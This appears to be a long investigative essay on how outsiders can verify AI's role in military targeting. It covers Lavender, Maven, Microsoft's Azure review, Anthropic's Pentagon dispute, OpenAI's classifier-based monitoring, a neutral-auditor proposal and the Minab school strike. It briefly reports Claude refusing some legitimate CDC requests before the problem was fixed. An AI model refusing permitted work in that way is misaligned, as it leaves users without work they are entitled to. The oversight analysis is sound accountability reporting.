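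Palantir told Airwars and The Intercept that its technology was critical to "the protection of civilians in the case of war". The quoted reply contained no figures, and the article included no response from the Pentagon, according to Bot Mutiny. Africa Command has previously disputed outsiders' counts. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *AFRICOM Pushes Back Against Claims of Civilian Casualties* reported that in 2019 the command maintained that more than 100 strikes since 2017 had killed no civilians. It has since admitted several civilian deaths.

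Repeating the study for the present campaign would be harder. American forces had carried out at least 104 air strikes in Somalia in 2026 by 1 December, according to *US Has Launched at Least 104 Airstrikes in Somalia This Year* (DeCamp, 2026). Maven is far more widespread than it was in 2017, but in 2025 Africa Command stopped sharing casualty estimates and assessments of civilian harm. Outsiders can still count the strikes it announces and collect local reports of deaths, but they no longer have the official statements that let them check one against the other.

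### Which questions did the four methods answer?

| Method and case | Was AI used? | Did it change the decision? | Did a person check effectively? | Was the system reliable? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insider testimony: Lavender | Yes, across a campaign, though the army disputes that it was AI | Yes, according to the officers | No, according to the officers: about 20 seconds for a junior target | In part: the army's own 90 percent, by a loose definition |
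| Matching admissions to deaths: al-Rawi | Probably | Unknown | Unknown, apart from the command's assurance | Unknown |
| Reconstruction: Barisha | Yes, according to Manson's book | Very probably | Unknown | Unknown: one detection |
| Before and after: Somalia | At the base, but not for any particular strike | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown: the rules changed as well |

Every firm answer about the software came from people who had used it, built it or worked for the military that used it. The victims' names came from relatives, survivors and local media. Moore described the February 2024 strikes to Bloomberg without mentioning al-Rawi, and al-Rawi's family had no reason to think an algorithm might have been involved until reporters linked Moore's account to his case.

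## Can the companies that supply the AI see how it is used?

A supplier knows its own model better than almost any outside assessor does, but it often can't see how the armed forces use it. How much it can see depends on who runs the computers and whose product the user is working in.

| Arrangement | What the supplier can see | Who holds the logs | How the supplier can stop the use |
|---|---|---|---|
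| Supplier's own cloud | Which services the customer uses, when and how much; the content only if the contract and any encryption allow it | The supplier holds usage and billing records; the customer controls its content and the logs of its own applications | By switching off the service |
| Government's classified network | Only what the government passes on, unless the contract provides a monitored connection | The government | Usually only by refusing updates or a renewal |
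| Model inside another company's product | At most the requests that reach the model, and nothing if the model runs on a closed network | The company that runs the product, or its government customer | Through its contract with that company |

Suppose an analyst asks a language model to summarise 30 reports about a building. If the model runs in the supplier's cloud, the supplier can at least record that an account sent a long request at 09:14 and got a short answer. On a classified network, that record is stored on a government server. If the model is part of another company's product, the product may add instructions and documents to the analyst's question and then display only part of the answer. Even if the model's maker could read the request, it wouldn't know what the analyst saw or clicked.

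The US military used Claude through other companies' products, including Maven, and on systems that Anthropic doesn't control. The commercial version of Claude has safeguards that can detect harmful activity as it happens and sometimes intervene. Claude Gov, the version for national security customers, only records risk scores for prompts. According to *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (US District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026), Anthropic can't read those scores and has no direct view of how the Pentagon uses its models. An inspector general could ask the Pentagon for the scores and read the prompts that scored high, but the scores wouldn't show what anyone did with the answers.

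Palantir's engineers probably see more, because the company operates Maven for the government. But they handle classified data on the government's terms, so they can't freely share it with a journalist or a foreign court.

### Microsoft and Unit 8200

The best-documented case of a supplier checking on a military customer concerns Microsoft's cloud platform, Azure. In early 2025 the Guardian and its Israeli partners reported that dozens of Israeli army units had bought Microsoft's cloud services. In a story carried by SecurityWeek, the Associated Press reported that the military used Azure to compile, transcribe and translate intelligence from mass surveillance, which it then cross-checked with its own AI targeting systems.

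Microsoft carried out an internal review and hired an outside firm to find further facts. In its *statement on the issues relating to technology services in Israel and Gaza* (May 2025), Microsoft said that interviews with dozens of employees and a study of documents had produced "no evidence to date" that anyone had used its technology to target or harm people in Gaza. It also acknowledged that it can't see what customers do with its software on their own servers, or what happens on the defence ministry's government cloud, which other companies supply. It added that militaries typically use their own or defence contractors' software for such operations. The review therefore didn't cover the systems where targeting software was most likely to be running.

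On 6 August the Guardian and its partners published a much more specific allegation, that Unit 8200 had moved recordings of millions of Palestinians' phone calls to Azure. +972 Magazine's *Microsoft storing Israeli intelligence trove used to attack Palestinians* draws on 11 Microsoft and Israeli intelligence sources and on internal Microsoft documents leaked to the Guardian. Three Israeli intelligence sources said that officers had used the recordings to plan lethal air strikes in Gaza. The documents suggested that Microsoft's servers in the Netherlands held 11,500 terabytes of Israeli military data, equivalent to about 200 million hours of audio, although it was unclear how much belonged to Unit 8200. Microsoft replied that it had not known of any use of its services to surveil civilians.

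Nine days later Microsoft opened a second review, led by the law firm Covington & Burling. Nobody involved read the ministry's data, because Microsoft promises customers not to access their content in this kind of investigation. The reviewers used Microsoft's financial statements, internal documents, emails and messages. On 25 September, Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, told employees that the review had found evidence for parts of the Guardian's reporting, including the ministry's use of Azure storage in the Netherlands and of AI services. Microsoft had therefore disabled some of the cloud storage and AI services used by a unit of the ministry.

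### What evidence decided the matter?

In *Update on ongoing Microsoft review*, Smith credited the Guardian, whose sources outside Microsoft had information that the company "could not access in light of our customer privacy commitments". Microsoft already had its billing records in May, but these show how much data is stored and where, not what it contains. The 11,500 terabytes, for example, could instead have been about five million hours of high-definition video. The Guardian's sources explained what the data was, and Microsoft's records then confirmed that the ministry was using storage and AI services of the kind the sources described.

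Microsoft's lack of visibility only partly explains why the first review found nothing. Some of the Guardian's best evidence came from Microsoft's own documents, one of which described daily contact between its engineers and the unit. An intelligence source said executives at the Israeli subsidiary weren't supposed to be told exactly what the data was, but that it was easy to guess. According to a report in the Israeli newspaper Globes, cited in The Decoder's *Microsoft tightens rules for conflict zones* (2026), Microsoft later investigated whether the subsidiary had been open enough with headquarters. The subsidiary's head has since left, along with several managers responsible for governance.

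Microsoft ended the services because its terms prohibit mass surveillance of civilians. It made no finding about air strikes, and could hardly have made one without reading the data. Microsoft's *Summary of 2025 External Investigation and Follow Up* reports that Covington finished its work without changing its factual findings. The Israeli military told +972 that Microsoft had never helped it to store or process data, which is hard to reconcile with Microsoft's records of the ministry's storage.

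The decision also had less practical effect than it might seem. Within days of the Guardian's article, Unit 8200 appears to have moved the recordings out of the Netherlands, and intelligence sources said it planned to put them on Amazon's cloud, according to Guardian reporting quoted in the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Microsoft terminates IDF's access to technology used to operate mass surveillance system*. Once the data was gone, Microsoft could no longer check how it was used. The digital rights group EFF still sees the case as a sign that companies can be held to their own human rights standards, even if incompletely. That seems fair, although it took a leak to hold Microsoft to its standards.

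A customer can also choose a supplier that outsiders will find it harder to get data from. In 2022 Israel's Justice Ministry warned that lawsuits abroad could force cloud companies to hand over stored data. Amazon and Google, unlike Microsoft, had agreed to build data centres in Israel under a government programme called Nimbus, partly to keep such data away from foreign regulators.

Microsoft has since promised stricter checks before it signs national security contracts and opened a channel for employees to raise concerns anonymously. It is also reviewing how it manages security clearances in some countries outside the United States. The review may be the most important change, because an employee with a foreign clearance may know exactly what a system is for but be forbidden to tell headquarters.

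### The limits Anthropic could not check

Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon concerned two promises that the company could not verify. In autumn 2025 the two sides were discussing the use of Claude on GenAI.mil, a Pentagon AI platform. The Pentagon wanted Anthropic to replace its usage restrictions with permission for "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of the restrictions but kept its bans on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans.

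Both bans existed only in the contract. To check whether the Pentagon was complying with the first, Anthropic would have needed the target records and Maven's logs, which hold the evidence of whether a person reviewed each strike. The ban also allowed Claude to help flag targets as long as a person made the decision, and an officer who accepted every suggestion within seconds might still have technically complied.

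Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, told the Pentagon that the company based its limits on its knowledge of its models' "capabilities, edge cases, and failure modes". Anthropic didn't consider Claude reliable enough for autonomous warfare, where a mistake could be grave. It also thought that existing law had not anticipated the surveillance that AI makes possible.

The Pentagon held that it, not a private company, must decide which functions are safe for its AI tools to perform, according to the judge's summary in the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Motion for Preliminary Injunction*. Hegseth told Anthropic that other vendors "would never hold any veto power" over the department. Officials also feared that lives could be lost if a model refused to cooperate during an operation, according to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department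 Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026). A Pentagon official told Lyngaas that responsibility for lawful use rests with the operator and the chain of command, "not within the software itself".

The fear of a refusal is reasonable, but it concerns Claude's training more than the contract's terms. Training can make a model refuse requests, which a contractual ban can't do. The government pointed to a case in which Claude had refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. The agency had been using the commercial version, and Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem.

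### Where the litigation stands

At the end of February and the beginning of March 2026, the government designated Anthropic a supply chain risk under two different laws, and two courts have since reached opposite results:

- On 27 August a federal judge in California ruled the designation under one law illegal and found that the government had retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism. The government had by then backed away from its claim that Anthropic had backdoor access to deployed models.
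- On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the designation under the other law by two votes to one. That law, in the majority's view, doesn't require bad intent. The court considered it sufficient that Anthropic trained the model and could in theory push updates to it, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026).

On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse expects the court to agree to a rehearing (2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*). The California injunction remains in force, but the Pentagon may still exclude Anthropic's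 products under the second law (Mondaq, 2026, *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA*).

Neither court ruled on whether a supplier may inspect how the military uses its model, but the cases give suppliers a reason not to ask. Anthropic defended itself partly by arguing that it could neither see nor alter Claude Gov after deployment, so a company that negotiates monitoring rights might give the government an argument against it. Even asking about an operation may be risky. According to Steptoe, the appeals court relied partly on evidence that Anthropic had said a potential operation would break its terms of use. But Amodei had said publicly in February that the company had never objected to particular military operations. Whichever account is more accurate, the government treated a question about compliance with the terms as a sign that the company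 was unreliable.

### What OpenAI says it can monitor

The Pentagon signed a contract with OpenAI just as its relationship with Anthropic collapsed. OpenAI accepted the wording "all lawful purposes", but in announcing the deal at the end of February it described more technical oversight than Anthropic had. Its models would run only in the cloud, OpenAI would keep control of its safety software, and staff with security clearances would stay involved. The company said this would let it verify independently that nobody crossed its limits, which also cover domestic mass surveillance and autonomous weapons. It would do this partly by running and updating classifiers, programs that flag certain kinds of requests or answers.

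If the arrangement works as OpenAI described it, the company can detect some violations that Anthropic could not. Outsiders can't confirm this, because OpenAI published only excerpts of the contract with its announcement. The excerpts cover what the Pentagon may do, but OpenAI described the monitoring in its own words rather than quoting the contract. It is unclear whether OpenAI's staff may read a flagged conversation, how long the logs are kept, or whether the company could report a violation to Congress.

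A classifier also monitors only what passes through the model, so it can't show how carefully an officer then checks the answer. The standard can also change, because the published clause on autonomous weapons applies where law or Pentagon policy requires human control, and the Pentagon has orders to rewrite its directive on the subject. If the new directive required less human control, OpenAI could monitor perfectly and find no violation in a use that would break the current rule.

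The Pentagon accepted this even though a supplier that runs and updates safety software has more continuing influence over a model than Anthropic had over Claude Gov. Anthropic's supposed influence was one of the government's main complaints.

### The Grok declaration

In June 2026 the government disclosed more about xAI's role in targeting than the company's customers or critics had established. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's AI chief, wrote in a sworn declaration in the lawsuit over xAI's gas turbines that the government version of Grok had contributed to workflows in Maven. According to Just Security, the military had used these workflows to deploy "over 2,000 munitions to 2,000 distinct targets within 96 hours".

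Stanley disclosed this because it helped the government's case that the military needed xAI. In the suit by Bilal Abdul Kareem, the journalist who believed he was on a kill list, the government had invoked the state secrets privilege to avoid confirming or denying it. Lawsuits can therefore reveal how the military uses AI, but the government will tend to volunteer only successes. The plaintiffs in the xAI case were suing over turbines, so they had little reason to press Stanley about error rates.

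A sworn statement is more reliable than a press release, since lying under oath is a crime, but this one is vague about what Grok did. "Contributed to workflows" could mean that Grok helped choose targets, or that it summarised documents after somebody else had chosen them. The period is also uncertain, though the 96 hours may well have been the first four days of the war, since US forces struck more than 1,000 targets on the first day. Claude was also in Maven at that time, and the quoted passage doesn't show which model worked on which target.

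A congressional committee could learn a lot by asking Stanley how he arrived at 2,000. If his staff counted log entries that connect Grok to individual targets, the Pentagon has the kind of record that Central Command apparently lacked in the al-Rawi case. If they counted every strike that passed through Maven, the number measures how much the platform was used and reveals very little about Grok.

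### Could a neutral auditor check instead?

A contract could avoid the quarrel over vetoes by naming a third party to do the checking. *A red line and oversight Framework for government AI contracts*, drafted by a former Google DeepMind employee for an AI company to adopt, would have a "mutually agreed neutral auditor" verify that the government respects the company's limits. One such limit is that a person must exercise appropriate control over each decision to use force.

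The draft sets out what reviewers should look at, including the number of recommendations per reviewer, the time spent on each decision and the quality of the information. These are sensible measures of whether people really check the software's output. The draft also deals with the three arrangements:

- In its own cloud, or on a customer's premises with a permanent connection, the supplier would monitor use and be able to suspend the service within 72 hours.
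- On networks with no outside connection, it would supply only models built for tasks such as translation, with licences that expire after a year. It would not supply models for targeting there.
- Companies that build the model into their own products would have to accept the same terms and pass them on to their subcontractors.

A neutral auditor would give the supplier more assurance than the Pentagon's promise about how it uses the AI. The Pentagon wouldn't have to show classified operations to a vendor or let a vendor decide what the military may do. The auditor could also hold security clearances that most of the supplier's staff lack.

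However, the draft specifies almost nothing about the auditor. It doesn't settle who would pay, or whether the auditor could see target records as well as the supplier's logs. Without the target records, the auditor could count approvals but couldn't tell whether they were right. The requirement that the auditor be "mutually agreed" also lets either side stall by rejecting every candidate, unless the parties name an auditor and a substitute before they sign.

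The draft's scope could also cause disputes. It covers AI that "materially contributes" to selecting targets but exempts intelligence analysis that supports human targeting decisions. A ranked list of buildings in Maven might count as either.

For anyone outside the company, secrecy is the bigger problem. The draft would protect the internal review body's findings with attorney-client privilege. The company could release them in its own defence, but a plaintiff couldn't obtain them, so a family suing over a strike might see only the findings that favoured the company. Employees would get an annual report of how many violations were found and how often executives overruled the reviewers. To inform the public, a clause would also have to send the auditor's results to an outside body, such as the inspector general or a congressional committee.

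A platform like Maven also has several suppliers. If each appointed its own auditor, one might approve the image model and another the language model, and nobody would examine how the image model's errors affected the language model. It would make more sense for the contract to name one auditor for the whole platform.

The last difficulty is that a company may lack the bargaining power to insist on an auditor. The drafter expected the Pentagon not to want such terms at all, and the Pentagon could turn to a competitor when Anthropic refused to give way. A company that insists when its competitors don't may lose the contract. Congress could remove that disadvantage by requiring an auditor in every contract for targeting software, though neither of the pending defence bills is known to do so.

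### How useful is a supplier as a witness?

Suppliers can help an assessor even when they can't see any targets. They know when they released each version, what changed, how the model did in tests and where it tends to fail. They may also still have old versions that the military has deleted, and nobody could replay a strike without the version used in it. Amodei's emails about Claude's weaknesses are an example of evidence from a supplier, and the public can read about them because Anthropic sued.

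The supplying companies' commercial interests make them less dependable judges. Microsoft predicted in internal documents that its work with Unit 8200 would bring in hundreds of millions of dollars over five years. A company with that much at stake has reason not to look too closely, and it can later say truthfully that it didn't know. A company that wants to reassure its employees may also exaggerate how much it can monitor. Companies don't always put revenue first, since Anthropic risked an agreement worth up to $200 million over its two limits, although a reputation for caution also has commercial value.

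A security clearance allows people to receive secrets but doesn't entitle them to specific information. The Pentagon granted Anthropic a top secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, but the company still had no direct view of how the military used Claude.

The Pentagon's strongest argument is that nobody elected these companies. A supplier that could switch off a model during a battle because it disagreed with a target would hold a power that belongs to the government. But a supplier could report a suspected violation without having that power. A law could require it to keep every version of a model it delivers and to tell the inspector general if it sees signs of unlawful use. Public officials would then decide what to do.

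Liability might push companies in the same direction. In 2026 a federal appeals court upheld a $42 million verdict against CACI, a contractor, over the abuse of prisoners at Abu Ghraib in Iraq. No court has held an AI company liable on similar grounds. If one did, suppliers would have a reason to document their checks, but also to sign contracts that kept them from knowing how their AI was used.

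## What did outsiders establish about the Minab school strike?

On 28 February 2026, two Tomahawk cruise missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school and its grounds in Minab, killing more than 150 people, at least 123 of them children. These details come from *Inside the U.S. ‘kill chain’ that destroyed an Iranian school*, a Bloomberg investigation published in the Los Angeles Times that included interviews with officials involved in the Pentagon's inquiry. Within two weeks, outsiders had learned who fired the missiles and that the targeting data was out of date. Specific information about Maven's role did not emerge until September, and nearly all of it comes from anonymous sources.

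### The missile and the building

The type of missile identifies the United States as the attacker, because no other party to the war has Tomahawks, according to MyJoyOnline's *UN experts find ‘reasonable grounds’ to believe US strikes killed 177 civilians*. Leaks also implicated the United States. Reuters reported on 5 March that an initial military inquiry had found American forces likely responsible. Six days later, The New York Times reported the same preliminary conclusion, named the weapon as a Tomahawk and described the targeting data as outdated, according to Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026). The Times's sources also said that Central Command officers had created the coordinates from Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) data, according to Middle East Eye. The Associated Press concluded from its own investigation that at least one American missile had hit the school, as The Korea Times'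 *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes* (2026) reports.

Officials told Bloomberg that some Pentagon personnel knew within hours that the strike was American. *U.N. Fact-Finders Accuse America of War Crimes in Iran* (Shalev, 2026) reports that Admiral Cooper, the head of Central Command, conceded on 19 May that the Pentagon's inquiry "correlated" the strike with an American missile. President Trump still said on 24 June, "I don't think it was us." Three weeks later he told Fox News that he doubted anybody could ever say what had happened.

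Outsiders could identify the building as a school from public sources. Military Times reported in March that Amnesty International had found on satellite images that a wall separating the school from the Revolutionary Guard's naval compound appeared between 2013 and 2016. Bloomberg's analysis of commercial images suggests that the school's walls and separate entrances were complete by 2017. An image from 2018 shows brightly painted walls, a football pitch and play markings on the ground. Reuters found that the school had a website and was active on social media.

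All of this evidence existed years before the war, so outsiders can reasonably infer, without seeing the target record, that nobody checked this target effectively.

Counts of the dead range from 156, according to the local prosecutor, to more than 175, according to Iranian officials. Shalev reports an independent count of 157, which supports the lower end. Neither the death toll nor the images can show how the building got on the target list.

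### What Congress asked, and what it heard back

On 12 March more than 120 House Democrats asked the Pentagon whether anyone had used AI, including Maven, to identify the school as a target, and whether a person had verified the target. Forty-six Senate Democrats had sent a similar request days earlier. Later that month, Military Times reported that the House members were still waiting for an official explanation.

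In the meantime, former officials offered their own explanations. Semafor's sources blamed humans because people had maintained the outdated data that went into Maven. Ihor Matviyuk, who runs a Ukrainian company that builds semi-autonomous drones, also thought the AI was not the problem. He had no inside knowledge, but he told Military Times it was "almost definitely" a strike on coordinates that someone had supplied. Later reporting has supported these explanations of where the error began, but they don't explain why nobody caught it. Reliance on Maven could have contributed to that failure.

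Stewart and Ali (2026) report in *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike* that in July more than two dozen Democratic senators, led by Kirsten Gillibrand, gave the administration a week to disclose the investigation's findings. The senators also wanted a briefing and a plan to prevent another such strike. They wrote that if the highest Iranian toll is right, the strike was the US military's largest civilian casualty incident since 1991, when it bombed a shelter in Iraq and killed more than 400 people. A Pentagon official replied that the investigation was ongoing and there were no updates.

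Cooper had testified to Congress in May that the investigation was "complex" because the school was on an active Iranian cruise missile base. A neighboring base would explain why Central Command was attacking the area, but not why two missiles hit a building that had stood behind its own wall for about a decade.

### The review that nobody ordered

The US military normally assesses the result of a strike in three stages. The first two answer basic questions, such as whether the missile hit and damaged the intended target. In the third, analysts, usually from the Defense Intelligence Agency, review all the available intelligence to work out what happened. According to CNN's sources, cited in The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike*, staff completed the first two stages within a week of the Minab strike. Military leaders had not ordered the third by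 early July, although it almost always follows a noteworthy strike immediately.

CNN's sources gave two reasons. One said the DIA's review could not run at the same time as the independent investigation that began in March. Another said the Pentagon wanted to avoid a repeat of 2025, when a DIA assessment undermined Trump's claim that American strikes had "obliterated" Iran's nuclear capabilities. The agency's director later lost his job. The first reason is at least plausible, since two inquiries can interfere with each other. The DIA would also have been an awkward reviewer, because it had supplied the outdated data.

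A general from outside Central Command led the March investigation and submitted findings in April. That made the investigation more independent than many military inquiries. But Cooper had ordered it and his command received the findings, so the general was not an outside assessor. CNN's sources also said that Central Command had "locked down" what service members told the investigators and let only a few officers see it. Commanders were still choosing targets in Iran at the time, possibly from the same database, and could have used the information to avoid a similar mistake.

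CNN had reported that senior commanders ignored warnings that intelligence on potential targets in Iran was out of date. Its sources said the commanders did so for "expediency" and that this led directly to the strike on the school.

### How the school stayed on the target list

The officials who spoke to Bloomberg described a series of small failures rather than one disastrous decision. The first was that nobody corrected a database entry after the site became a school. Intelligence staff had classified the site as a Revolutionary Guard facility, which it once was.

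An analyst noticed changes at the site in 2019 but recorded them in a system not connected to the main targeting database. The building also came up for review several times without anyone updating the database, according to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*.

The Decoder also cites a New York Times report that the imagery behind the strike was seven years old, which would date it to about 2019. By then the school had its own walls and entrances, and a commercial image from the year before had shown its painted walls and play markings. Old imagery alone may therefore not explain the mistake. Either the military's image was much less clear than the commercial one, or someone looked at an image of a school and trusted the label in the database. The target record should contain the image, so an assessor with access to that record could probably tell which happened.

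Staff then had less time to finalise the targets because the administration wanted an overwhelming first attack. The Revolutionary Guard's navy was high on Central Command's list. Staff fed the Minab site into Maven along with other potential targets, and the site emerged as one of those recommended for the first day. Preparing such lists had taken hours in earlier conflicts, but with Maven, staff did much of that work for Iran in several minutes.

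General Caine, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, had said that months or years of planning went into the opening strikes. Even so, the site could have been in the files for years before staff assembled the final list in a rush. The rush would then have come when someone had a last chance to ask how old the information was.

About 21 people could have done a basic check of 1,000 targets in one eight-hour day, assuming each target took ten minutes to look at in a recent commercial image and search for online. The search would very likely have found the school, which had a website.

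Specialists in civilian harm mitigation might have done this work. None reviewed the Minab site, partly because Central Command's team had shrunk from ten people to one and partly because commanders had decided not to involve the team in planning. Such reviews were not compulsory but had become routine. Bloomberg considers it unclear whether a review would have raised doubts about the site. A review would have included mapping the civilian surroundings, so it seems that it should have found a school, though one person could hardly have reviewed 1,000 targets in time.

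A former senior intelligence official quoted by The Decoder considered it unthinkable that a commander would skip the optional vetting process on the first day of a new campaign, but it remains unclear whether Central Command skipped it. Jack Shanahan, the retired general who once led Project Maven, said there was no excuse for a command that failed to verify its intelligence.

Bloomberg's account deserves considerable weight because its main sources took part in the internal investigation, and what they said about the outdated data agrees with earlier reports by The New York Times and CNN. But the sources chose what to disclose, and the account relies on their descriptions rather than on the target record or the logs. An official who opposed Hegseth's staff cuts, for example, might emphasize the cuts more than the full investigation does.

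### What did staff expect Maven to do?

The officials said some people at Central Command relied too much on the AI in Maven, expecting it to flag stale information or inconsistencies in the intelligence behind a target. Bloomberg could not establish why they expected this.

This differs from the usual form of automation bias because staff may have treated the absence of a warning as evidence that the data was sound. That mistake is harder to detect afterwards, since the system would have logged no alert and no response to one. An assessor would have to read the training material and the contract, and ask the staff what they had believed. The mistake can also spread through a headquarters. If an analyst assumes the software checks the age of the data, and the lawyer assumes the analyst or the software has done so, everyone can approve the target in good faith without anyone checking.

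A Palantir spokesperson told Bloomberg that the company is not responsible for the quality of the data or for finding gaps in the intelligence, and that nothing shows its software caused the mistake. Two people familiar with Palantir's Pentagon contracts agreed that the government is primarily responsible for the quality of the data. They added that users of tools like Maven often come to understand the tools differently from how the contract describes them.

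Palantir's denial is fair but incomplete. Nobody has reported that Maven malfunctioned, and over-reliance is a failure by the people who relied on it and those who trained them. But Palantir's reply leaves out what Maven displayed for this target. The staff overlooked a warning sign if the screen showed that the classification hadn't been updated for years, but the design made the mistake easier if it showed a military label with no date. The lack of public evidence against the software is also not very informative while the logs remain secret.

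Palantir has since added features to Maven that re-examine the intelligence behind a target and flag inconsistencies that human reviewers may have missed. A person familiar with the work said the features have already caught some anomalies. Maven can therefore do at least part of what the staff had expected. An assessor could run the new features on the Minab file as it stood on 27 February. If they flagged the school, that would show that an automatic check could have prevented the strike, but not that Palantir had broken its contract by failing to supply one earlier.

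Former senior officers now work for Palantir. Some of them have high-level clearances and keep the software running at Central Command's headquarters in Florida. They may know what users had been told about the software, which makes them obvious witnesses for a congressional committee.

People created the incorrect entry and failed to correct it. Software then processed the entry, and some staff trusted the software to catch errors it wasn't catching. It is therefore too simple to say that humans, not AI, were to blame, or that Claude picked the school. No public evidence appears to connect Claude, as distinct from the rest of Maven, with this building. The school might also have been on the list without any AI, because planners who wanted to attack the Guard's navy could have taken the same entry straight from the database.

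### The UN mission's finding

On 4 March, the UN fact-finding mission on Iran condemned the American and Israeli attacks, and Iran's retaliation, as contrary to the UN Charter (reported by Le Poidevin, 2026). On 17 September, it found reasonable grounds to believe that, in striking the school, the United States had committed the war crime of launching an indiscriminate attack.

The mission based its attribution of the strike on the type of missile and on media reports about the preliminary American inquiry. Those reports came from leaks, so the mission and the journalists are not fully independent sources on this point. The missile type is stronger evidence because it doesn't depend on what officials chose to disclose.

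The mission also concluded that the building was "the intended point of impact", which rules out a stray missile or damage from the attack next door. Survivors said the school was hit twice. Bloomberg later reported that the officials said the site was on the target list, which supports the mission's conclusion.

The most extensive evidence is that the building was recognisably a school. The Times of Israel's *UN mission* quotes the mission's list of visible features: murals for children on the outside walls, school signs and playground areas. The mission also cited public reporting that satellite images from before the strike appear to show children in the courtyard. The school had been open since 2016, and the mission found no information that anyone used it for military purposes.

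The mission's most contestable finding is that the Americans attacked while aware of a substantial risk that the building was civilian, and were reckless about that risk. It concluded that their failure to update the databases and confirm the target "went beyond mere negligence". Recklessness is a lower standard than the one for Evin prison, where the mission found that Israel had deliberately attacked a civilian object. For Minab, the mission did not have to show that anybody knew the building was a school.

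The Minab attack was "indiscriminate" because the attackers failed to establish what the building was, even though both missiles hit what they were aimed at. In the other American strike the mission examined, on a sports centre in the town of Lamerd, it considered the weapon too imprecise for a populated area, whatever the intended target was.

The mission had to infer from outside that those responsible were aware of the risk. It asked the US government for information and meetings in June but received no response, according to Gulf News' *Report finds US attacks on Iranian school, sports complex*. CNN's report that commanders ignored warnings about old intelligence would support the inference. Some of Bloomberg's account weakens it, because an officer who sincerely believed that Maven would flag stale data may not have been aware of a substantial risk. A court trying that officer would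 need to know who had received the warnings and whether anyone had a good reason to trust the software.

In March, Human Rights Watch had made the more modest claim that using outdated intelligence showed a failure to take all feasible precautions. That claim is easier to establish from public evidence because it concerns what planners could have done rather than what they were thinking.

The mission interviewed 73 people for its report, but presumably far fewer spoke about Minab, because the report also covers Iran's violent suppression of protests. The mission's chair, Sara Hossain, told the Human Rights Council on 21 September that the findings captured only part of the violations and that further investigation was needed (UN Geneva, *HRC 63- Human Rights in Iran*, 2026).

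The US government rejected the report without addressing its evidence on the school. White House spokeswoman Anna Kelly said the Human Rights Council had "accomplished nothing for human rights" and that only Iran had committed war crimes in the conflict. The State Department said it gave the findings no credibility and noted that the administration had withdrawn from the council. The Pentagon declined to comment on an outside organisation's report. Central Command had been more specific about Lamerd, denying that it had carried out any strike there and saying the munition looked more like an Iranian cruise missile. Outsiders can check such a denial against video, and the mission said footage of the strike contradicted this one.

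### Was a commander supposed to be there?

An early Reuters story about the UN report, carried by The Straits Times as *UN mission finds grounds to believe US committed war crimes in Iran*, gave a different explanation of the mistake. It said the mission reported that the United States had relied on intelligence suggesting a senior Iranian commander was at the site and had not adequately verified it. The corresponding passage in a later Reuters version, The Business Times' *UN mission cites possible US war crimes in Iran strikes*, does not mention a commander and instead describes the failure to update the targeting databases. The Times of Israel's account, which quotes the mission at length, also refers to the databases. Reuters may have corrected an error, so the commander's presence should not be treated as an established part of the mission's findings.

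Both explanations could still be true. A report that a commander was at the Guard's compound in Minab might have led planners to the compound's database entry, which still included the school.

But the two explanations would imply different kinds of failure. The officials Bloomberg cited said planners attacked the facility because they thought it belonged to the Guard's navy. In that case, correcting the classification would probably have removed it from the target list. If planners were after a commander, they might have considered attacking the building even after learning it was a school. The legal questions would then have included whether the commander was there and whether killing him could justify the expected civilian deaths. The target record should state why staff nominated the site, so it would probably show which explanation is correct.

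### The report that has not appeared

Officials told Bloomberg that the Pentagon's investigation had been nearly complete for several months. In October, advisers to Hegseth told some Pentagon staff that they planned to withhold the report until after the November midterm elections at the earliest, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*. Officially, the investigation was still open. The Pentagon does not appear to have released the report by early December.

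More than 70 Democratic lawmakers wrote to Hegseth on 8 October with further questions about civilian casualties in Iran, including those at the school. The House defence bill would require the Pentagon to give the final report to the House Armed Services Committee within 30 days of completion. The Senate's draft also seeks to compel the release of this and other civilian harm investigations. The Pentagon could put off the House deadline by continuing to describe the investigation as ongoing, which a fixed date would prevent.

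The Army's investigation of an Iranian attack shows what outsiders can learn from even a limited release. On 1 March, the day after the school strike, a drone killed six Army Reserve soldiers at Port Shuaiba in Kuwait. The Pentagon confirmed that its investigation ended in June, but the Army did not begin briefing the soldiers' families until mid-November, according to CBS News' *Army investigation defends handling of deadly Iranian drone strike*. The families received a heavily redacted report of nearly 400 pages. The Army has not published it, but the Associated Press obtained a copy on 2 December.

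The Army concluded that it had made "every effort" to prevent casualties. According to The Straits Times' *Army made 'every effort' to prevent deaths from Iranian drone in Kuwait* (2026), more than 50 pages of the Army's report are blank, and the readable parts recommend no disciplinary action. But the report also includes sworn statements from soldiers who had worried about the port's security, and some of these conflict with the Army's conclusion. Reporters could use those statements to question the Army's judgement, but they have neither conclusions nor sworn statements for the Minab strike.

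In AP's *US Army probe finds Iranian drone that killed 6 soldiers in Kuwait*, an official explained that the Kuwait investigators were establishing the facts of the attack rather than looking for wrongdoing. Major Stephen Ramsbottom, who was wounded in the attack, has asked Congress for an outside investigation because he doesn't think the military can investigate itself. If soldiers who survived an attack can't get an outside investigation, the families in Minab are unlikely to get one by asking the Pentagon.

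The Army took about five months to share its Kuwait findings. At that pace, the findings on Minab that Central Command received in April would have come out in September. A redacted version might well omit the details of Maven but could still include when the site was last reviewed and how many people approved the target.

### What is known about AI's role in Minab

| Question | What is established | By whom, and on what evidence | What would settle the rest |
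|---|---|---|---|
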